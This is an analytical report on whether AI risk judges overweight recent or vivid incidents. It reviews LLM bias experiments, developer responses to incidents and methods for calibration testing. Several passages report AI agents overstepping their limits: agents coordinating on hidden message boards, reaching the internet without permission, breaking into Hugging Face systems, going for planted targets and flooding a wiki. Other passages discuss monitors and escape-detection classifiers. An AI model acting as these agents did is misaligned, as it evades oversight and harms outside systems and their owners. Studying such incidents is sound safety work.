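Before an AI judge weighs any evidence, a system has to choose which documents the judge sees. Developers often have a language model do this by sorting search results by relevance. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the date alone affects the order. Seven models first sorted 100 passages for each search query. The researchers then added an invented publication date to every passage and changed nothing else. The dates rose one year at a time, from 1926 for the passage ranked first to 2025 for the passage ranked last. The models then sorted the passages again.

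The average date of the top ten passages moved later by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. One passage moved 95 places in the ranking. The shift was generally smaller for larger models, and only about 1.4 years for GPT-4o, but every model showed it. In a second test, four open models chose between two passages that human assessors considered equally relevant. When the researchers dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025, the models reversed up to a quarter of their choices on average.

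Both tests probably make the preference look larger than it is. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so even random reshuffling would have made the top ten newer. In the other test, the researchers always gave the old date to the passage the model had preferred, so every reversal counted as a preference for the newer date, even if adding a line of text had unsettled a close choice. Giving the new date to the preferred passage in half of the pairs would have separated the effect of the date from the effect of the added text.

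This kind of preference would bias an AI risk judge when it selects past incidents, before any are weighed. If an auditor asks a model for the five most relevant incidents and the model favours recent ones, the estimate will overrepresent recent failures even if the auditor weighs all five correctly. RiskLens avoids this problem during selection because its matching formula ignores the date.

### What old evidence is worth to a model

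With real news, nobody knows exactly how far a forecast should move. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses, where a formula gives the right answer. They told each model that a coin had an unknown but fixed probability of heads, so the models had no reason to discount old tosses.

The main experiment has four steps:

1. The model receives 64 old tosses, either written out one by one (a *record*) or as totals, for example 27 heads and 37 tails (a *summary*).
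2. It then receives 16 new tosses, of which 4 or 12 are heads.
3. It estimates the coin's tendency to land heads.
4. The researchers repeat this with different shares of heads and fit the equation

estimate = *c* + *a* × (share of heads in the old tosses) + *S* × (share of heads in the new tosses).

In this equation, *c* is a constant, *a* measures how closely the estimate follows the old tosses, and *S* measures how closely it follows the new ones. With *m* new tosses, the evidence weight, or what the model's existing belief is worth in new tosses, is

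*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*.

If an ideal observer starts out considering every probability of heads equally likely, that assumption counts as two extra tosses. After 64 old and 16 new tosses, *a* is 64/82, or 0.78, and *S* is 16/82, or 0.195. The evidence weight is 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64, which correctly matches the number of old tosses. A model that keeps all its answers close to 50% might have half the ideal *a* and half the ideal *S*, but its evidence weight would still be 64 because the ratio measures only the balance between old and new evidence.

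The new tosses get *m*/(*m* + *w*) of the total weight, which for a single new observation is the *K* of the drift model. Sixteen new tosses after 64 old ones should get 16/80, or 20%.

| Models and form of the old evidence | What 64 old tosses were worth | Share given to 16 new tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 64 | 20% |
| Nine open models, record | 20 to 53 | 44% to 23% |
| Nine open models, summary | 9 to 151 | 64% to 10% |
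| Three of the open models after written reasoning, either form | 58 to 67 | 22% to 19% |
| GPT-6 Sol, record | 67 to 72 | 19% to 18% |
| GPT-6 Sol, summary | 39 to 49 | 29% to 25% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, either form | 58 to 64 | 22% to 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, either form | 66 | 20% |

When the open models read the old tosses one by one, they overweighted the new ones in every case the researchers could measure. When they read a summary of the old tosses instead, they gave the 16 new tosses more than three times their proper share at an evidence weight of 9, but only half their proper share at 151.

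Errors of this size could change a safety decision. Suppose a log shows 8 failures in 64 earlier test runs and 6 failures in 16 new ones, with no change to the system. Pooling them gives 14 failures in 80 runs, or 17.5%. A judge with an evidence weight of 9 would estimate

(9 × 0.125 + 16 × 0.375) / 25 = 28.5%,

and a judge with an evidence weight of 151 would estimate 14.9%. If the developer's limit were 20%, the first judge would raise a false alarm. If the limit were 16%, the second judge would miss a real breach.

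The nine open models had between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, and the larger ones gave weights no closer to 64 than the smaller ones did. The wording of the question also mattered. Li and colleagues asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would give equivalent answers to both. Qwen3-32B weighted a summary of 64 tosses as if it were 128 tosses under the first question and 42 under the second. The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, weighted the same kind of summary at 9 under the first question and 25 under the second. By analogy, a judge might react differently to the same incident depending on whether staff ask how many failures to expect next year or how likely the next run is to fail.

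A model can estimate correctly from the evidence so far and still react incorrectly to new evidence. In one comparison, researchers selected cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate after a record as after a summary, so an accuracy check at that point would have found no difference. They then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller open models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In a fifth, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary.

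New tosses given as totals also moved the estimates about twice as far as the same tosses written out. Layout affected another measure, the probability a model gave to heads as the next symbol in the text, which the researchers could test in three models. When 16 new tosses appeared under a heading that announced new observations, this probability moved 1.8 to 3.8 times as far as an ideal observer's estimate would have. When the same tosses simply continued the line of old ones, the probability did not move in one model, barely moved in another, and moved slightly too little in the third. A briefing that puts the latest incidents under a separate heading might therefore get a stronger reaction than one that lists all incidents in a single table.

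Li and colleagues propose that the open models work out a new estimate from the text in front of them each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. The weight of the old evidence would then depend on how that text is written. This explanation fits the results when three of the models reasoned in writing before they answered. They wrote down the old totals, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the sum, and the evidence weight was between 58 and 67 for both records and summaries.

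Counting in writing introduced a different error. After a record of 64 tosses, the final answer matched the true totals in only 64% to 79% of cases, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary, mostly because the models miscounted. In one example, a model counted 26 heads instead of 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. Miscounting by one makes little difference in 64 tosses, but it would change the estimated rate by a third in a record with only three incidents.

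In a side test from the same experiment, three small models read a description of 100 coin flips in which the share of heads changed halfway through, and then predicted the next flip. Their predictions followed the last fifty flips far more closely than the first fifty. This was sensible because the rate had changed and nothing in the text said it was fixed. But the same models gave too much weight to new tosses even when told that a coin's rate was fixed. They may generally favour the latest part of a text, which helps when conditions change but makes their predictions worse when conditions are stable.

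### Evidence that can't be counted

Incident reports usually give a judge a summary rather than a list of outcomes like coin tosses. The judge may read that some kind of failure is rare, or that a vendor puts the rate at 1 in 20,000, without learning how many runs the claim is based on. Li and colleagues tested something similar by telling models that a source had reported a certain probability of heads, and that the source's past reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time.

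The three commercial models tested, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, gave such a reported rate very little weight. They treated it as worth between 0.7 and 2.1 tosses, so 16 new tosses got about 90% of the weight or more. When the prompt instead instructed the models to assume a particular probability, none of them changed its answer, whatever the new tosses showed.

Giving a reported rate little weight isn't clearly a mistake. If a good source says a coin lands heads 25% of the time, it is probably right, but a sensible observer who then saw 12 heads in 16 tosses would conclude that it was wrong this time. If the new tosses agreed with the source, the observer should keep believing it, so no single evidence weight describes both reactions.

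These models could all add up two sets of counts almost perfectly, but even with written reasoning they treated a rate without a sample size in quite different ways, because they had to decide for themselves how far to trust the source. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the reported rate and used only the new tosses. Qwen3-32B usually calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B mixed the rate and the tosses in proportion to the source's past accuracy about as often as it used the tosses alone.

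This is the closest the coin experiments come to the work of an AI risk judge. A judge given the counts, such as 3 failures in 60,000 runs, can pool them with later results. If the briefing gives only the rate, the judge must estimate the sample size, and a few new incidents may then outweigh a rate based on a very large sample. A developer would see the resulting jump in the risk estimate as overweighting, although the briefing had left out the sample size the judge needed to avoid it.

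### The tie with professional forecasters

The best AI forecasters do about as well as professional forecasters, which would be unlikely if they regularly overreacted to news. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

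This is strong evidence that the best bots do not make large errors with news on questions of this kind, but weaker evidence that they weigh old and new evidence correctly. Professionals may also overweight recent events, so a tie might show only that the errors are similar. In a team of ten bots, individual overreactions can also cancel out. And over a few summer months, the latest news is often the most useful evidence, so a forecaster that relied on it too heavily would lose little accuracy.

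Accuracy scores also change surprisingly little when evidence is badly weighted. Suppose a judge has data on 64 old and 16 new tosses of a fair coin. If it pools them correctly, its expected Brier score on the next toss is 0.253. If it gives the new tosses 64% of the weight, as with an evidence weight of 9, the expected score is 0.257. The second method more than doubles the variance of the judge's estimates, but almost all of either score comes from the unavoidable randomness of the toss. Two forecasters could differ this much in how they update and still have scores too close to tell apart after several hundred questions.

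The Metaculus comparison also provides little evidence about rare events. A bot can forecast elections, share prices and product launches well but still respond poorly to the third failure in 200,000 runs. Many questions about AI risk are never publicly resolved, so developers can't use the outcomes to improve their forecasting bots.

### Which findings still apply to the strongest models

Many of the best-known findings come from models that nobody would now choose for an important forecast. In experiments on stock ordering, models of the GPT-4 generation showed *demand-chasing*, which means they moved their next order towards the latest period's demand, as people do, even when demand varied at random. That result is now only of historical interest, as are the 30-bias scores and the tests of date preference unless someone repeats them on current models. The news experiment in which a forecaster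 did worse than a constant forecast of 15% used a model with 7 billion parameters. In the four-model comparison, only GPT-5, the newest model, gained from news overall.

Old results can still apply to judges in use today. Developers who need to check millions of transcripts have a financial reason to use small models for the first pass, and some safety tools are built on the model that was current when their makers tested them. A weakness in a 7-billion-parameter model matters if that model selects which incidents a stronger one reviews.

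The coin experiments give the most direct evidence about current models. Gemini 4 Argon weighed records and summaries almost correctly, and so did Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before nearly every answer because users can't switch reasoning off. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, weighed records well but treated a summary of 64 tosses as if it contained 39 to 49. It therefore gave 16 new tosses 25% to 29% of the weight instead of 20%. This is overweighting in the strict sense, though much milder than in the worst open models. Long-running AI agents often replace their logs with summaries to save space, so a judge built on such a model could become somewhat more reactive to new evidence each time its history was summarized.

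A fixed adjustment can't easily correct for this, because some of the open models react too strongly after a summary and others too weakly. A developer would have to measure how much weight its own judge gives to evidence, with the question and form of briefing it uses in practice.

The second premise is therefore true only of some language models under some conditions. When the evidence consists of counts and the model writes out the sum, overweighting nearly disappears. The strongest models have not shown similar success when the evidence lacks a denominator, and most public reports of AI incidents lack one. None of these experiments varied how vivid an incident was while holding the counts fixed, so the effect of vividness on current models remains unmeasured.

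## How incidents shape tests and thresholds at AI developers

An AI judge that overreacts to an incident does harm only if its estimate changes what somebody tests, stops or releases. Evidence on this third premise comes mostly from AI developers' own statements. Developers write more about their responses to public incidents than about routine safety work, so these statements probably make them look more driven by incidents than they are.

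### How a failure becomes a test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In May, OpenAI said that staff had discussed the risk of such *sycophancy* for some time, and that its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Some expert testers had felt that the new version was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, the other test scores were good, and the users who tried the update liked it. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to the process.

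Something similar happened with self-harm, which OpenAI had included in its tests for years. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over their son's suicide, which followed months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. In October, it added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI had already described emotional reliance in May as a research topic that was not yet part of the release process.

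Both times, OpenAI knew of the risk beforehand but required a test for it only after a public failure. The timing suggests that publicity mattered, but it doesn't show that the company overreacted. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Most presumably came to no harm from the chatbot, but that many conversations would have justified thorough testing earlier, even without a lawsuit.

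A failure can lead to new safety tests even if it isn't publicised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer whose answers cite the documentation for OpenAI's o1 model says it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks.

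### Permanent tests and what they displace

Software engineers call this practice *regression testing*. When they fix a fault, they keep a test for it and run that test on every later version, because a new change can bring an old fault back. The case for doing this is at least as strong for AI models, since retraining can alter many behaviours at once. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI rechecked its safeguards against every jailbreak (a prompt that gets past them) from earlier testing periods and started a new round of attacks. Unlike an incident count, a permanent test also gives successive models the same exposure, so their failure rates can be compared.

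However, tests for past failures take time that could go to other tests. Suppose a team has time to examine the results of 200 tests per release, adds 30 tests a year for past failures and never drops one. After five years, 150 of the 200 tests are for old failures, and 50 remain for everything else. Automated grading lets the team run more tests, but people still have to investigate surprising results. The team could run each old test on every third release, but it would then sometimes find a returned fault two releases late.

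Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, to pass a test without fixing the wider problem. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents had been taking, and placed tempting targets in the simulated security systems around them. OpenAI reports that its earlier model Sol, without production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of tests, and that Astra never did.

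The new test uses hard tasks for good reason. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident. These made up 22% of the tasks in ExploitGym but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The new test covers the general case of an agent stuck on a task that may be impossible, not just the break-in that made the news.

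If Astra's perfect score came from 100 such tests, it would still be consistent with a true rate of attempts of up to about 3%. OpenAI has been training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, and it says many of these advances are going into its next generation of models. A model trained this way might pass the test and still misbehave when something other than an impossible task triggers the behavior. OpenAI cautions that future incidents may not resemble this one.

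In an August 2026 account of using Claude agents to repair known alignment failures, Anthropic noted that some failures may be so rare or so recent that no benchmark exists for them. Automated repair of this kind will favour failures that people already know how to measure.

In September 2026, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026). Without those results, a judge that compared Astra's scores on the old tests with a later model's scores on the new ones could conclude that the later model was worse when the tests had only become harder.

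### Two failures and one testing budget

A team that rushes to test whatever was in the news may be making the best use of its time. Suppose class A failures made headlines and cause losses of 20 units a year, while class B failures got no publicity and cost 40. A round of testing, including repairs, removes 60% of the loss from A but only 20% of the loss from B, whose failures are harder to reproduce. The first round would save

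A: 20 × 0.60 = 12 units

B: 40 × 0.20 = 8 units

A deserves priority even though B causes twice the losses. An outsider who knew only the losses and the headlines would wrongly accuse the team of overweighting A.

A judge can also overweight A without changing the decision. If it estimates the loss from A at 40 units instead of 20, A still comes first. At a true loss of 13.3 units, a round on either class would save 8, so overweighting A can change the decision only below that point. If the true loss were 10 units, a round on A would save 6, and a judge that doubled its estimate of the loss would wrongly send the team to A.

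The comparison between A and B changes when the team can run several rounds. If each further round removes the same share of the remaining loss, a second round on A saves 4.8 units and a second round on B saves 6.4.

| How the team spends three rounds | Total loss removed |
|---|---|
| One on A, two on B | 12 + 8 + 6.4 = 26.4 |
| Two on A, one on B | 12 + 4.8 + 8 = 24.8 |
| Three on B | 8 + 6.4 + 5.1 = 19.5 |
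| Three on A | 12 + 4.8 + 1.9 = 18.7 |

The best plan is one round on A and two on B. In this example, doubling the estimated loss from A does much less damage than never moving on to B. A team whose judge made that error would choose the second row and give up 6% of the possible benefit, while a team that spent all three rounds on A would give up 29%.

Real teams don't know the 60% and the 20% in advance. They learn how well testing works on a class of failure by trying it, so they have a reason to put some effort into the unpublicised classes even when the estimates favour A.

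*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in late July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, so whoever oversees them would have to weigh one class of risk against another.

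### The summer of 2026

OpenAI's largest incident began with smaller ones. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents in a shared software service. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says an internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to the agents' improvised message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not have to stop.

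On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. The people leading that response did not know about the board or understand its significance. By 8 July, the agents had a new board. Over the following days, while looking for answers to their test, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down, and it announced its involvement two days later.

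OpenAI therefore seems to have given recent incidents too little weight in May and June. The company says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals should have triggered a faster response. The decision of 27 June may have been more reasonable than it now looks, because OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff had rightly dismissed. Outside reviewers could not fill this gap because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

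OpenAI quickly stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. Those break-ins had already happened, so the publicity increased only the share of incidents that were reported.

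On 7 August, OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this finding on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments, and said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns.

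On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. This type of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. The company made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as Sol. It also said its Preparedness Framework would have to change.

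The new monitoring requires extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", because the 20% applies only to monitored models. If a company monitored half of its models' work, monitoring would add 10% to the computing power it uses to run models, and a smaller percentage to its total, which includes training.

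OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation, and built a classifier to detect attempts to escape. It also asked outside testers to verify that a test environment is sealed, check that the tasks can be solved, and tell the model explicitly what it may not touch.

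OpenAI has published more since then. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the incident to governments as a reason for stricter industry standards. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company. Two days later, *Managing frontier AI risk* explained OpenAI's safeguards from training to release. The rewritten Preparedness Framework had apparently not appeared by early December.

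Publicity had its most visible effect on disclosure. On 4 September, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September, with six reports covering the previous six months. OpenAI may already have been working on these rules, but the exposure probably at least led it to publish them sooner.

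### What moved and what stayed put

These measures differ in kind, and only some of them changed a safety threshold.

| Change at OpenAI | What it altered |
|---|---|
| Astra rated Critical | The assessment of one model, against an existing threshold |
| Stronger isolation of training and tests | Safeguards |
| Compulsory monitoring from Sol's level upwards | Monitoring coverage, with a new capability cut-off |
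| Pause after a severe alert unless staff can show it is false | Risk tolerance |
| Stricter conditions for large training runs | Thresholds, without published figures |
| Planned framework rewrite | Possibly the capability thresholds themselves |

OpenAI judged Astra by the definition of Critical in its April 2025 framework, so the best-known threshold did not change, but others did. OpenAI says it used the two-week pause partly to strengthen its alignment "thresholds", and that it set "higher bars" for the environments of its largest runs. Without figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new limits are proportionate to the evidence.

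The change in tolerance is clearest in how staff handle alerts. In June, the staff on call let an evaluation continue after an alert. OpenAI has since adopted a 30-minute rule, under which a severe alert stops the activity unless staff can show that the alert is false. A doubtful alert can therefore lead to the opposite decision even when the estimated probability of real danger is the same.

Wider monitoring complicates later risk estimates. Before the incident, OpenAI's monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the agents broke out. Alerts from spring and autumn 2026 therefore reflect different monitoring coverage, and an AI judge would have to correct for this before comparing them.

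### Incident or capability?

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI presented the August measures as part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable, not just a reaction to the breach. OpenAI's written statements vary in emphasis. On 18 August it cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems.

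By mid-August OpenAI had a serious incident and a model that might be Critical. Either would have been a good reason to isolate its systems better and monitor more, and the public record isn't enough to determine which mattered more. The incident was also evidence of capability, because the agents had found previously unknown security flaws and combined them. Even a perfectly calibrated judge that knew only about the break-in would have raised its estimate of what OpenAI's models could do.

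Immediately after the incident, before the Astra results existed, OpenAI restricted models from running code. It added monitoring for all of Astra's work with tools after its finding of 7 August. It is harder to tell whether the incident or the Astra results led to the two-week training pause, because neither statement gives the pause's dates. If it began in July, the Astra results can't have caused it.

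Anthropic offers a partial comparison because it acted before the summer's disclosures. In early April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Its reason was that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. That month it also froze changes to its training environments, after problems had begun to arise faster than staff could check them, and flagged over 10% of the environments in use. A developer can evidently take substantial precautions without a public incident. Yet ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the reassignment of engineers as part of the response to the summer's break-ins. Readers who attribute every measure announced after an incident to that incident will overestimate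 its influence.

Anthropic already knew from Claude's growing capabilities that it needed more protection, but Claude's break-ins showed it one place where protection was missing. The company says that its spring effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened.

Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two explanations. Dated internal risk estimates from before the incident, between the incident and the Astra results, and after both would show how much each changed OpenAI's view. A rule published in advance, such as a fixed pause whenever a model might be Critical, would show that a pause did not depend on news coverage. If OpenAI relaxes its monitoring after a year without incidents, while its models remain as capable and no better aligned, the incident was probably the stronger motive. A company with an equally capable model and no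 public incident of its own would be a useful comparison, but after the summer's disclosures it would already know about other companies' incidents.

### The part played by AI judges

None of these accounts shows that an AI judge's risk estimate determined a pause, a rating or a new threshold. OpenAI based Astra's rating on automated benchmarks and expert-led attacks on hardened software. A benchmark that checks whether an attack works measures ability, so it doesn't need an AI to judge the danger. People in the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership take the final steps.

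AI judges supplied some of the evidence. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, and the company found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the flags. Together with the alert of 27 June, which may have come from a tool without AI, this suggests that people sometimes react less than automated systems do. But companies rarely write about false alarms their staff correctly ignored. Two known mistakes among an unknown number of dismissals are weak evidence of whether people or monitors judge better.

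Monitors have gained more power to interrupt work since the summer. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action and ends the task before alerting a person. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work pauses by default after a severe alert. If one of these monitors overreacted, it would interrupt work immediately, whereas earlier a sceptical engineer might have ignored the alarm. The third premise is therefore more plausible for alarms than it was in June 2026, though still not for decisions about capability levels.

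The incident also changed an AI judge directly. While investigating it, OpenAI improved its monitor's *recall*, the share of real cases it catches, for the types of behaviour that had occurred. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on a case it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle a different one. The tuning could also cause false alarms about harmless behaviour that looks similar, such as an agent leaving itself notes for later. Whether that amounts to overweighting depends on how many false alarms the change added and how many other kinds of misconduct the monitor still misses.

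### Risks that are on no list

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that it had not yet thought of. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* lists identifying unknown risks among the framework's processes. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped the explicit commitment to this search, stopped tracking persuasion, and moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change on persuasion.

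OpenAI's position is partly reasonable, because a category with no content can't have a test or a threshold, and a company that tries to prepare for every risk may not prepare properly for any of them. OpenAI calls the framework a living document and expects to update it as it learns more. But the company may first learn of a new risk from an incident. A framework that adds risks only once they are known will tend to follow incidents, even when all the judges who apply it are well calibrated.

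The dispute is about risks that nobody has described, a narrower group than risks that have never caused harm. The 2025 framework covers unprecedented harms if someone can name a plausible route to them. OpenAI dropped harmful manipulation and loss of control from that document, but included them in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 for models covered by the EU AI Act.

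The Hugging Face incident gives the critics only partial support. Researchers had worried for years about agents exceeding their permissions, and OpenAI already had monitors that could detect it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitors were not running on this model because the company had underestimated its abilities. A search for unknown risks would not have corrected that mistake. It might have helped with the message board, since cooperation between agents with separate tasks was a less familiar danger. But an internal team had noticed the board by late May, and the warning went no further.

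AI judges can help search for problems without starting from past incidents. OpenAI has reasoning models look through old ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for points where the user's mood worsened. The models consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and OpenAI then groups the cases by theme. Another method, which OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* calls LASER, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating.

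Both methods can find failures that no journalist has reported, but they select what looks suspicious, so the share of failures in their results is not a base rate. What they find also depends on which warning signs they search for. The users who tried the flattering update of April 2025 liked it, so a judge that looked only for worsening moods would probably have missed many of their conversations.

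## How to check whether a risk judge is calibrated

Coin-toss experiments can show how a model balances old and new counts, but not how a widely reported break-in affects a judge in its daily work or whether events happen as often as the judge predicts. To find out, a developer needs to run an experiment on the judge, log its forecasts, measure the actual failure rate and audit the decisions that followed.

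### An account that adds no count

An *insertion test* checks whether a story changes an estimate when the numbers stay the same. The tester gives the judge a table covering 24 months, with 10,000 agent runs each month and a total of 8 incidents. One of the incidents happened last month and another eighteen months ago. The tester states in the prompt that the system, its use and the underlying failure rate have been stable throughout. The judge estimates how many incidents to expect in the next 100,000 runs. The rate in the table is 8 in 240,000, or about 3.3 per 100,000.

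Other versions of the prompt add a vivid account of an incident that is already in the table, with the deleted files, the furious customer and the engineer's night at the office. Half of them date the account to last month and half to eighteen months ago, with otherwise identical wording. Each account has to name the table entry it describes, because the judge could otherwise reasonably count it as a ninth incident. Two more versions use a dry log entry of the same length, in case extra text of any kind moves the estimate. An overreacting judge might give these estimates per 100,000 runs:

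| Added to the table | Dated eighteen months ago | Dated last month |
|---|---|---|
| Dry log entry | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Vivid account | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The count is the same in all four versions, so every answer should be about 3.3. Vivid writing raises this judge's estimate by 0.7 when the incident is old, which is a salience effect. Moving the vivid account to last month adds another 1.2, which is a recency effect. With dry log entries, the date makes almost no difference, so a tester who used only those would have passed this judge.

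The tester has to state in the prompt that the incident rate is stable. Otherwise last month's incident might reveal more about the present system than an old one, which would justify some difference in the judge's estimates. The tester should also ask about frequency and damage separately, since a vivid account often contains information about the damage.

The test needs many pairs of prompts, because a model's answers vary with small changes of wording. Suppose the difference between two paired answers has a standard deviation of 30% of the estimate, for reasons unrelated to the story. With 100 pairs, built from different incidents and phrasings, the standard error of the average difference is 3%, and the test would usually detect a shift of about 8% or more.

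*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used a similar design to study *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number in the prompt. Models saw the same number presented either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. If a model's estimate shifts equally far in both cases, the model is reacting to the number's presence, regardless of its value as evidence.

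A strong model may divide 8 by 240,000 and ignore the story. That is a good result, but most incident reports come without such a table. A second round of the test should therefore use the judge's usual briefing and add the story as a further report of an incident the briefing already mentions. The exact right estimate is then unknown, but it should be the same with and without the story. Neither version shows whether the judge's estimates are too high or too low overall, since a judge could ignore every story and still overestimate the risk tenfold.

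### A forecast log sorted by time since the last incident

The general level shows up in the judge's record. For this check, the developer stores every forecast before anyone knows the outcome, and notes how long ago the last publicised incident of that kind happened. The developer also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as publicised, such as coverage by three national news organisations. After a year or two, an invented log might look like this:

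| Time since the last publicised incident | Forecasts | Average forecast | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two weeks | 200 | 12% | 5% |
| Two weeks to three months | 200 | 7% | 5% |
| Over three months | 300 | 4% | 5% |

Soon after incidents, the judge's forecasts were 7 percentage points too high. If the outcomes are independent, the standard error of the observed 5% is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.0154,

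or about 1.5 points, so the gap is about 4.5 standard errors. A more cautious calculation starts from the judge's own figure. If each of the 200 events really had a 12% chance, ten or fewer would happen in only about one log in 1,600. Either way, chance is a poor explanation.

We need the other two rows to connect the error with incidents. A judge that estimated 12% all year would be too pessimistic in general, regardless of recent news. Here the error shrinks as time passes after an incident. The small gaps in the lower rows could be due to chance.

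But outcomes are often not independent. Several forecasts may concern the same model, so that one hidden flaw makes them all come true, or staff may ask the same question every week. In the extreme case, the 200 forecasts are really 20 questions, each asked ten times, and the ten events are one event counted ten times. The standard error then grows to 4.9 points, and the gap shrinks to 1.4 standard errors. If 20 independent events each had a 12% chance, one or none would happen about 29% of the time, so the log would be weak evidence of miscalibration. An analyst should count separate questions about separate systems, or at least group related forecasts before calculating the error.

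A forecast can also lead people to prevent the failure it predicts. If the judge gives a 12% chance of failure and the developer adds a safeguard that stops it, the forecast will look too high even though it was right. To avoid this, the developer can ask for the probability of failure if the safeguards stay the same, and score only the forecasts for systems whose safeguards weren't changed. Or it can run a second copy of the judge and keep that copy's forecasts hidden from everyone until the outcomes are known.

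The questions may also differ, since staff who have just read about a break-in tend to ask about their most exposed systems. Asking the judge the same list of questions every week removes that problem. People also look harder for failures after a scandal, so the developer has to search for outcomes equally thoroughly in every period.

### How many clean runs are enough

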